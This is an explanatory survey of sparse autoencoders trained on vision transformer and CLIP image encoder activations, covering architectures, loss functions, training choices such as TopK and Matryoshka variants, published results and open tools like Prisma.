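# Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers and CLIP image encoders

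## What is a sparse dictionary of an image encoder?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Image search compares these vectors, classifiers sort them, and chatbots that accept pictures take them as input. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and a sparse dictionary is an attempt to make them readable. It is a long list of directions in the encoder's vector space, often tens of thousands, chosen so that a weighted sum of just a few roughly rebuilds the vector of any given image. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as rain or a golden retriever, so the directions in the sum show roughly what the picture contains.

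Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the vectors of an already trained encoder. One unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is a *feature*, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. The method became popular in language model research in 2023, and researchers began applying it to vision models in 2024. Most of the vision work studies CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, a later encoder that, like CLIP, learned from images and their captions. Researchers don't give the SAE a list of concepts, and its training doesn't guarantee that a feature will match one.

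### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

These encoders are mostly vision transformers. The transformer was originally designed for text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by feeding it square patches of an image instead of words, changing as little else as possible.

Cutting an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed width, which also happens to be 768 in ViT-Base (the larger ViT-Large uses 1,024). The network then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, because it otherwise has no information about where the patch was in the image. The resulting vectors are called *patch tokens*. The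 network also puts one more vector, the *CLS token* (for "class"), at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts out the same for every image, but by the last layer it has to summarise the whole image.

Every layer then updates all 197 tokens in two steps:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for a patch of fur can include information from a patch with an ear in it. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each token separately, and "norm" is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in range. The "z +" at the start of both lines matters for dictionaries because it means that each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The vector is therefore a running total of the starting patch and everything the layers so far have added, called the *residual stream*.

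Most SAEs for vision transformers decompose the residual stream at one layer. ViT-Base has 12 layers and 197 tokens per image, so a single photograph supplies 12 × 197 = 2,364 vectors that an SAE could decompose. A dictionary of patch tokens can show which patches of the image a feature is active in, while a dictionary of the CLS token gives one list of active features for the whole image.

### CLIP and DINOv2

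The content of those vectors depends on what the encoder was trained to do. For CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their case) and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, for all N × N combinations of image and text. The loss rewards high similarity for the N true pairs and low similarity for the N² − N false ones. This trains the networks to match images with their text without using class labels.

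CLIP can then classify images without further training. For each class name, a user encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and picks the class whose sentence lies closest to the image. With this method, the best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of images on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. It did poorly at counting objects and classifying satellite photographs. The shared space also lets anyone building a dictionary compare a direction found in the encoded images with words.

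Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained *DINOv2* on 142 million images and no text, arguing that a caption only approximates what a picture contains. Training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, and two tasks. In the first, the networks receive different crops of the same picture. Each turns its CLS token into a probability distribution over a set of learned categories, and the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution pₜ with its own, pₛ, by minimizing −Σ pₜ log pₛ. In the second, the student receives the picture with some patches masked and is trained to match the teacher's output at those patches, which the teacher receives unmasked. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights, which makes the teacher steadier than the student.

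DINOv2's masking objective trains its patch tokens directly. CLIP's loss uses only the final summary vector, so it trains the patch tokens only through their effect on that vector. This difference is a reason to expect different dictionaries from the two models, even on the same photographs.

### Why not read the neurons one by one?

The simplest way to interpret a vector is to take one coordinate, or *neuron*, at a time and collect the images that give it the largest values. This sometimes works, but *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers optimise an image to excite this neuron, they get whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron like this is *polysemantic*, and it makes a network's wiring very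 hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

How much of a network is like this is debatable. The same essay reports thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and concludes that the typical one is understandable. It also gives an example that suggests how the mixed ones arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a pure car neuron, which responds to wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the car signal is spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This mixing possibly saves room, since the network seldom needs to tell cars and dogs apart in the same spot.

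*Superposition* is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, as directions that overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. To see when a network would use these extra directions, they trained a tiny network to represent five input features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

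The pentagon arrangement also causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The readings for the two far corners are about −0.81, and a ReLU, the standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero, sets these to zero. A network can tolerate the remaining interference as long as neighbouring features are rarely active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the two conditions as sparsity and tolerance of some interference, and infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

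Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each with its own correct prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training on this loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

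There is a separate reason to look beyond neurons in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the vectors there, and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them, would give exactly the same network with entirely different coordinates. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, and one has to look for what the stream encodes in directions instead.

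### The basic autoencoder

Suppose that each activation vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a large set. The task is to recover the directions from the vectors alone. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard recipe, which comes to three lines:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

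Here x is the activation vector, of width d. The *encoder* subtracts an offset b from x, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a second offset a and applies the ReLU. This gives n feature activations f, many of them exactly zero after training. The *decoder* multiplies each activation by its feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction x̂. E, D, a and b are learned. The number of features n is normally much larger than d. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for a CLIP encoder of width 768, an *expansion factor* of 32.

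The loss has two terms, and reducing one tends to increase the other. The first is the squared error between the input and its reconstruction. This term is not enough by itself, because an SAE with more features than dimensions can copy its input perfectly while every feature stays active and none means anything. The second term therefore penalizes the sum of the activations, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, this sum equals the activations' L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Penalizing the *number* of active features, known as L0, would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Stevens and colleagues therefore use the L1 norm during training and L0 afterwards, when choosing between finished SAEs.

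An autoencoder could lower its sparsity penalty without making the activations sparser. Doubling the length of a direction and halving its activation would halve the penalty on that activation but leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing every direction at length 1.

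### An example in two dimensions

Take a dictionary of three directions, or atoms, in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All have length 1, the last because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Now let the activation be (1.2, 1.6). Two of its exact decompositions are

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with an L1 cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8

2 × (0.6, 0.8), with an L1 cost of 2.0

Both reconstructions have zero error, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the single atom. Blending the two does not lower it further. If the third atom has strength t, between 0 and 2, the penalty is 2.8 − 0.4t, which falls steadily until the first two atoms are no longer used. The same holds for any activation that lies exactly along one atom. An atom of length 1 at strength f contributes a step of length f, and no series of steps to a point is shorter than the straight line to it, so using that atom alone always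 gives the lowest penalty for an exact reconstruction.

The example also shows why encoding is harder than decoding. The encoder has to learn to discount overlaps between atoms. If it only took each atom's dot product with the activation, (1.2, 1.6) would give 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so all three features would be active and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice too large. If the encoder's row for the first atom is (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), the output for (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0, as it should be, while the activation (1.2, 0) still gives 1.2. A single matrix and a ReLU can't get every such case right. Finding the sparsest decomposition exactly is computationally intractable in general, and Bricken and colleagues see some merit in a weak encoder, because a stronger search might find structure in the activations that the network itself can't use.

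The penalty also makes every active feature a little too weak. When only the third atom is active, at strength f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. Several newer SAE designs exist largely to avoid this shrinkage.

More troubling, to my mind at least as a matter of arithmetic, is that the calculation knows nothing about meaning.

If one atom stood for "red" and another for "round", and the photographs included many tomatoes, the SAE could lower its loss by using a third atom for "red and round", even if the encoder doesn't treat that combination as one thing. A low loss shows that the dictionary can describe the encoder's activations accurately with few atoms at a time, but showing that those atoms are the encoder's own units requires other evidence.

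### From image patches to CLIP

The two-part loss predates the networks it is now used on, and it was first applied to images. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They cut 16 × 16 pixel squares from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and looked for a set of 192 patterns that could rebuild any square using only a few at a time. Their loss was squared error plus a penalty for spread-out activity. Nearly all the resulting patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the brain cells. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance and ignores sparsity, did not produce such patterns. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding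 with an overcomplete basis set*, focused on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. Nearly all SAEs today use such codes, but they decompose a trained network's activations rather than pixels.

Work on language models revived the approach. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of small models, then had a larger model describe each feature and use the description to predict where the feature would be active. On this test, features scored well above neurons and principal components in early layers, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, but most of the features were more specific.

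Vision SAEs turned out to need far fewer training examples. Hugo Fry trained one on the CLS token of a large CLIP model with little more than ImageNet's million or so images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) counts his experiment among the early vision work. Fry found features for rain, taxidermy and animals eating other animals. On average, 26 features were active per image, and together they accounted for 86% of the variance in the activations. Another group, interested in readable classifiers, independently did something similar.

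Most of Fry's features fell into a cluster that fired very rarely, had no discernible theme, and pointed in nearly the same direction, so the useful dictionary was much smaller than its nominal size. When Fry replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, CLIP got slightly better at matching ImageNet pictures to their labels. The most likely explanation is that an SAE trained on ImageNet keeps the directions that vary within ImageNet and discards others that CLIP needs for the wider range of images on the internet. If so, a dictionary describes how an encoder represents one collection of images, and ImageNet is an unusual collection, with dogs making up 118 of its 1,000 classes.

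*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) studied the effects of changing features in an SAE applied to 1.4 million of CLIP's final image vectors. The SAE's dictionary had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 ever became active. Kandinsky 2.2, an open image generator, can turn a final vector back into a picture, so Daujotas could raise or lower a feature, add back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and look at the result. These edits changed the time of day, moved a subject from one photograph to another, or turned one animal into three.

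To preview a feature, Daujotas added it to a plain template image at 7.5 times its highest natural activation. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly displayed the intended change. This is better evidence than a set of hand-picked examples because the sample was random and because editing tests a direction's effect, whereas top-scoring images only show what the direction correlates with. But the result relies on one reviewer and on activations higher than any real image produces. It also shows only that a generator can turn the direction into a visible change, not that CLIP uses the direction when it matches images with text.

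The follow-up, *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP*, used a more varied set of 5 million images from the web. The share of variance explained dropped from 88% to 65%, with about 60 features active per image. Daujotas attributes the drop to the variety of the images. This is plausible, but he didn't report how many features were active in the first experiment, and the percentage of variance explained is hard to interpret without that number. Several features often covered the same subject with slight differences, so Daujotas clustered them into groups that a user could turn up or down together.

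*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies SAEs to InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, rather than a transformer. But researchers knew its early neurons better than those of any other vision model, so Gorton could check SAE features against them. Earlier work had catalogued a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation, but no neuron covered some orientations. The SAE recovered features that closely matched the known detectors, along with new ones that filled several of these gaps. Gorton tested the curve features on synthetic curves of controlled angle and radius. For other features, Gorton looked at images from across the whole range of activation, since the top few can make almost any feature look coherent. The paper presents these features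 as examples, not as a systematic survey.

One of the neurons Gorton decomposed responds to curves in two very different orientations and had long been suspected of superposition. The SAE split it into a detector for each curve, but also a third feature that still detected both. Gorton suspected this third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger.

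## How are these autoencoders trained, and which choices matter?

Gorton got different curve features from the same network by changing one penalty, so a dictionary depends on its training as well as on the encoder. Researchers mostly debate the sparsity mechanism, but several more mundane choices come before it.

In a fairly typical run, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 32 × 32 pixel patches and vectors of width 768. An expansion factor of 64 gives 768 × 64 = 49,152 features, and the SAE's encoder and decoder matrices together hold about 75 million weights, nearly as many as CLIP's image encoder. Each image gives 49 patch tokens and one CLS token, so one pass (an *epoch*) through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images yields about 64 million vectors, or roughly 15,600 training steps in batches of 4,096. They tried learning rates from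 0.00001 to 0.1, raising the rate over the first 200 steps and then slowly lowering it.

### Which layer and which tokens?

CLIP computes its output from the CLS token alone after the last layer, so the patch tokens after that layer have no effect on the output. Researchers who want patch features therefore often use the second-to-last layer. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) does this for CLIP, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does it for SigLIP2 and DINOv3, newer versions of SigLIP and DINOv2. A third option is to use CLIP's final output vector, after its projection into the space shared with text. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses this vector, which makes the features easy to compare with words.

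Joseph and colleagues trained some SAEs on all 50 tokens together. This is simple, but the CLS token supplies only one vector in 50 and behaves differently from the rest: in one of their first-layer SAEs, the average token activated 57 features and the CLS token about 3. *From Activation to Intervention* trains separate SAEs, with 16,384 features for DINOv3's patch tokens and 4,096 for its CLS token.

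Some vision transformers produce a few patch tokens with unusually large norms, mostly in empty background, and seem to use them as scratch space for internal computation. Later models have *register tokens*, which are extra tokens added for this purpose. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains a separate SAE on each of three groups of DINOv2 tokens: register tokens, the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, and ordinary patch tokens.

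### Normalisation

The length of the activation vectors affects training because the two terms of the basic loss scale differently. If every vector doubles in length, the squared error goes up fourfold while the L1 penalty doubles, so the same λ has half the relative effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract the average vector and then multiply everything by one constant so that the average length is √n for vectors of width n (about 27.7 for a width of 768). Settings found on one encoder may then work on another.

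Scaling all activations by a single constant doesn't change the relative differences in norm between tokens. A token with five times the norm of its neighbours still contributes 25 times as much squared error when reconstructed with the same relative accuracy, which is a good reason to separate out the high-norm tokens.

A related problem is that a single dominant direction can make the standard measure of reconstruction misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which one direction accounts for a share w of the variance, sometimes more than 99%. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so the share of total variance left unexplained is about (1 − w) times the share left unexplained in the other directions. For one model, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside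 the dominant direction. They suggest removing this direction before training and adding it back afterwards. The same arithmetic applies to any image encoder with a similarly dominant direction.

### Dictionary size, batches and data

Expansion factors in the vision literature range from 1 to 64 and beyond, and the benefit of a larger dictionary depends on the layer. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the CLS token of a large CLIP model, with about 20 features active per image. On the final output vector, increasing the dictionary from 768 to 49,152 features raised the variance explained from 70.1% to 79.1%, but 3,072 features already reached 77.1%. At layer 11 of 24, the same increase from 768 to 49,152 lowered it slightly, from 74.7% to 73.5%. Better reconstruction is therefore a weak reason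 to use very large dictionaries, at least with about 20 active features per image, though dictionary size also affects how specific the features are.

Batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors are common. Patch tokens need shuffling before batching because neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike. With 256 patch tokens per image, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 would come from only 16 photographs. *From Activation to Intervention* shuffles its patch tokens for this reason.

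The amount of training varies widely, partly because a CLS token gives only one vector per image. *From Activation to Intervention* used 2 million vectors for its CLS dictionary and 100 million for its ImageNet patch dictionary. Pach and colleagues ran 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors, or about 410 million vectors. For CLS tokens, that is about 320 passes through ImageNet. More passes give the SAE longer to fit the same photographs but don't add new concepts.

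### Features that never fire

A feature that is inactive on a given vector contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from that vector. If it becomes inactive on every vector, it normally stays that way, and researchers call it dead. Dead features can make up much of a dictionary, as they did in Daujotas's first SAE.

As a precaution, Joseph and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues both started the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each feature initially responded to its own direction. Joseph and colleagues also used "ghost grads", an extra loss that gives dead features a training signal.

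A newer remedy, often called AuxK, uses the part of the vector that the SAE has failed to reconstruct:

e = x − x̂

auxiliary loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is a reconstruction of the error e from the few dead features that come closest to firing. This gives those features a gradient and trains them to capture what the live features miss. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper, adding the auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead features in the final training run from 286 to zero, and the reconstruction was about as good.

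Training also requires a rule for when a feature counts as dead. *From Activation to Intervention* labels a feature dead after it fails to fire on 100,000 CLS tokens, while *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, uses 256,000 tokens. Either rule can mislabel a working detector for a rare concept. If a concept appears in one photograph out of 200,000, a perfect detector for it has about a 60% chance of not firing on any of 100,000 photographs.

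### L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The remaining choice is the rule that determines which features are active. All the usual rules start from the same raw scores, π = E(x − b) + a, with one score per feature.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the basic version, f = ReLU(π). The penalty shrinks the activations and only indirectly controls how many are nonzero, so researchers have to try many values of λ. Joseph and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹² to 1. For SAEs trained on the output of one MLP in the middle of CLIP, lowering λ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised the variance explained from 77% to 98%, but it also raised the average number of active features from 368 to 1,840. The output vector has only 768 coordinates, so neither description is short, and the second uses more numbers than the vector itself.

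**TopK** drops the penalty and sets the number directly:

f = TopKₖ(ReLU(π))

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the squared error, usually with an auxiliary loss for dead features. The loss doesn't penalize large activations, so the ones that are kept don't shrink. The drawback is that k is fixed, so a photograph of a clear sky gets exactly as many features as one of a crowded market. In Joseph and colleagues' TopK SAEs, 64 active features explained between 68% and 83% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer.

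**BatchTopK** keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B vectors, so a photograph of the market can have more active features than one of the sky. But a photograph's features then depend on which other photographs are in the batch, which is unacceptable after training. Pach and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold for each feature, estimated from the smallest activations kept in a number of batches. After training with k = 20, their SAEs activated between 19 and 25 features per image on average.

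**JumpReLU** learns the thresholds during training:

fⱼ = πⱼ if πⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU passes activations above a threshold through at full strength, and the number of active features can vary from image to image. The loss typically penalizes L0 directly, which requires an artificial slope around each threshold during training. Both the width of that sloped region and the strength of the penalty need to be chosen; L1 also requires tuning the penalty strength. *D-Scope* raises the penalty gradually over the first 10,000 steps, for both L1 and JumpReLU, so that the SAE can learn something useful before the penalty reaches full strength.

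Archetypal SAEs restrict the directions they can learn, and matching-pursuit SAEs choose features one after another instead of all at once.

### What sparsity costs

No mechanism removes the underlying trade-off. Pach and colleagues measured it by training SAEs on CLIP's final output vector with four budgets. They reported R², the share of variance explained, and a monosemanticity score (MS), which is higher when the images that activate a feature are more alike.

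| Active features per image (K) | R² | Mean MS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The returns from raising K diminish quickly. Each additional feature explains about 3.3 percentage points of variance between K = 1 and K = 10, but under 0.3 between K = 20 and K = 50. The features also get less specific as K rises, although even at K = 50 their mean score is well above the 0.01 of CLIP's own neurons. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20, which is a judgement about how much reconstruction to give up rather than a strict optimum.

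The results also depend on the size of the dictionary. The paper's caption gives an expansion factor of 16 for these runs, but the K = 20 result matches the paper's other results for an expansion factor of 1, or 768 features. With 12,288 features, the same kind of SAE explained 77.6% at K = 20. That is more than the smaller dictionary explained with 50 active features, so at this layer a larger dictionary can partly make up for having fewer active features.

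### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity can also cause *feature absorption*, a distortion that reconstruction scores don't reveal. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for golden retrievers. The SAE can learn to include the general dog direction in the retriever feature, so that a photograph of a golden retriever activates that feature alone instead of both. The dog feature then responds to all dogs except golden retrievers, which makes it harder to interpret.

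A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is meant to prevent it. The features come in a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct the input several times, using only the first m features each time:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₁:ₘ‖²

For a dictionary of 768 features, Pach and colleagues' settings give groups ending at features 48, 144, 336 and 768. If the dog feature is in the first group and the retriever feature is in the last, the early reconstructions can't use the retriever feature, so the dog feature has to fire on retrievers too. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy of 20 features. In the ordinary SAE, parent features failed to fire when their children did, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided the problem.

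Nesting can be combined with any of the mechanisms above, since it changes only the reconstruction loss. When Pach and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK, R² on CLIP's output vector fell by between 1 and 3 points, and it fell least with the largest dictionary.

There is only weak evidence that the nesting matches a human hierarchy. The same paper trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with groups sized to match the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, the researchers took the 16 photographs that activated it most and measured how far down the tree of life their common ancestors were. Later groups were generally more specific, but the average depth only rose from 3.33 in the first group to 4.06 in the last. The second group was less specific than the first, although the first group's average is noisy because it has only three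 features.

Zaigrajew and colleagues use the Matryoshka name for a different design. They nest the number of active features instead of the dictionary. During training, the SAE reconstructs each vector with its 64 strongest features, then its 128 strongest, and so on, doubling up to the full dictionary, and the loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σᵢ αᵢ ‖x − x̂ with the kᵢ strongest features‖²

The weights αᵢ are either all equal or larger for the small budgets. After training, the user can pick any budget or keep every feature that the ReLU leaves positive.

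On ImageNet, the version that favours small budgets left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, against 17.2% for a TopK SAE with k = 64 and 1.1% for one with k = 256. After training, 4 of its 6,144 features were dead, compared with about 300 for the TopK SAEs. The paper presents this as the best available combination of accuracy and sparsity, measuring sparsity as the share of features that are zero, which is 83%. That still leaves about 1,050 active features for each image, which is more than the 768 numbers in CLIP's vector and too many for a short list of concepts. This version also yielded fewer features that clearly matched a single word, 140 against 238 for TopK with k = 64. Its main advantage is that one trained SAE works at many budgets, whereas the reconstructions of TopK SAEs stop improving soon after the number of active features passes the number used in training.

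### Penalties on top of TopK

TopK became popular because it made the L1 penalty unnecessary. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) argue that a penalty is still useful if it is applied before the selection. In a standard TopK SAE, a feature that narrowly misses selection has no effect on the reconstruction, so the loss does not reduce its activation. The feature can respond weakly to many kinds of images and occasionally be selected for one where it doesn't belong.

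Their first penalty adds up the activations that TopK rejected and pushes them towards zero. It leaves the selected activations alone, which avoids the direct shrinkage of the L1 penalty. The second penalizes a ratio:

Σ fⱼ / √(Σ fⱼ²)

The ratio uses the activations before the selection. If n features are equally active, the ratio is √n regardless of their strength, so 64 features give 8 and 4 features give 2. Lowering the ratio therefore concentrates the activity in fewer features without reducing its overall size.

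Both penalties apply only to features that TopK selected for at least one image in the batch. Otherwise, they would constantly push unselected features towards zero, with nothing pushing the other way. When the researchers removed this restriction in a CLIP run with k = 32, the first penalty left 933 of the 8,192 features dead, instead of 25.

They tested three encoders, two image collections and three values of k, with three random seeds each. The first penalty raised the mean monosemanticity score in every case, with almost no change in R². The size of the gain varied a lot. On ImageNet with k = 64, it went from 0.464 to 0.505 for CLIP but only from 0.576 to 0.591 for SigLIP2. A vision transformer trained on class labels improved the most, from 0.346 to 0.474 at k = 32. (These scores use a different normalisation from Pach and colleagues', so the two sets aren't comparable.)

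Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximize monosemanticity on separate validation images, so some gain on that measure was likely. They did not use class labels to choose the strengths, which makes their second test more convincing. For each feature, they found the ImageNet class that activated it most often and measured that class's share of the feature's total activation. For CLIP with k = 64, the average share rose from 22.6% to 30.2%. The ratio penalty brought smaller gains on both tests but made the SAE's reconstructions less sensitive to the number of features kept after training.

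Bringing back an L1 penalty can also make a TopK SAE's features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan found that only 6.4% of the 50 most important features in a TopK SAE on GPT-2, a small language model, reappeared when they retrained it from another random start. Adding an L1 penalty on the selected activations raised this to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The penalty's strength matters, since Jacquier and colleagues found that reconstruction got worse when they strengthened an L1 penalty that also covered selected activations.

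### Building sparsity into CLIP

All these SAEs are trained on a pretrained encoder's activations, and they all lose part of the signal. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead train a new CLIP whose own output is sparse. They widen the final projection from 768 to 55,296 coordinates, a factor of 72, and put a ReLU after it. They use no decoder or reconstruction loss, only CLIP's usual objective of matching images with their captions.

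This produces sparsity even though the loss has no sparsity term. The paper cites earlier proofs that contrastive learning with non-negative outputs is equivalent to a form of matrix factorisation, but there is also a simple geometric reason. Vectors without negative entries can't point in opposite directions, so the lowest similarity they can reach is zero, and only when they share no active coordinates. CLIP's loss pushes each image away from thousands of wrong captions at once, and the easiest way to avoid overlapping with all of them is to use few coordinates.

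In small-scale tests with 15 million image–text pairs, both changes were necessary. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and widening helped only with the ReLU. TopK and an L1 penalty, which impose sparsity from the start, worked worse than the ReLU, under which sparsity develops gradually. Qin and colleagues also adjusted the sparsity by capping the number by which CLIP multiplies its similarities before computing the loss. A lower cap gave fewer active features, though they say they can't fully explain why.

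Qin and colleagues then trained two ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, along with an ordinary CLIP for comparison. In the main sparse model, 0.66% of the features are active on average, or about 365. It averaged 75.6% on six general classification benchmarks, against 75.1% for the ordinary model, and 81.0% against 80.4% on six fine-grained ones. But it did worse than the ordinary model on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider projection also adds 14% to the vision network's parameters, and they leave open whether the gains come from the sparsity or the extra parameters.

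For comparison, they ran the same benchmarks on CLIP activations reconstructed by an SAE from Prisma, an open toolkit. Average accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 56.6% on the general benchmarks and from 71.1% to 69.5% on the fine-grained ones. They compared interpretability using Clarity, the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet, the collection as a whole scored 0.485, the Prisma SAE 0.519, and the sparser of the two new models 0.559. About 86% of that model's features became active on at least two ImageNet images, compared with 45% of the Prisma SAE's.

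This comparison is uneven, though, because the Prisma SAE was trained on the smaller ViT-B/32 and had 916 features active per image on this test, against 344 for the sparse model. Pach and colleagues' SAEs use about 20, and features are generally more specific when fewer are active. A fair test would train a modern TopK or Matryoshka SAE on the ordinary ViT-L/14 that Qin and colleagues trained alongside their sparse models. Training a sparse model also can't replace SAEs for understanding an existing encoder, because the features it produces belong to a new model trained from scratch.

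## Which trained dictionaries and tools are open?

Shared dictionaries save work and make results from different groups easier to compare. Qin and colleagues, for example, compared their sparse models with an SAE downloaded from Prisma instead of training one themselves. Training a dictionary can be fairly quick. A Prisma SAE for CLIP's CLS token took just under five hours, not counting the runs spent finding good settings. Most of the public files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models and data.

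### Prisma

Prisma, a toolkit by Joseph and colleagues, gives access to more than 75 vision and video transformers through one interface. It uses *hooks*, which are named points in a network where a user's code can read or replace a vector during the forward pass. For example, there is a hook for the residual stream after each layer and another for the output of each MLP. Without hooks, a researcher has to find where each model's code keeps these vectors, because developers organise their code differently.

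The toolkit comes with more than 80 trained SAEs, mainly for CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The CLIP set covers every layer, with separate SAEs for the CLS token, for the patch tokens and for both together. Prisma-Multimodal, the project's Hugging Face account, also has SAEs trained on two narrower datasets, CelebA (celebrity faces) and Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds to test whether a classifier relies on the background). These SAEs are reasonable for studying misleading cues but poorly suited to surveying what CLIP represents in general.

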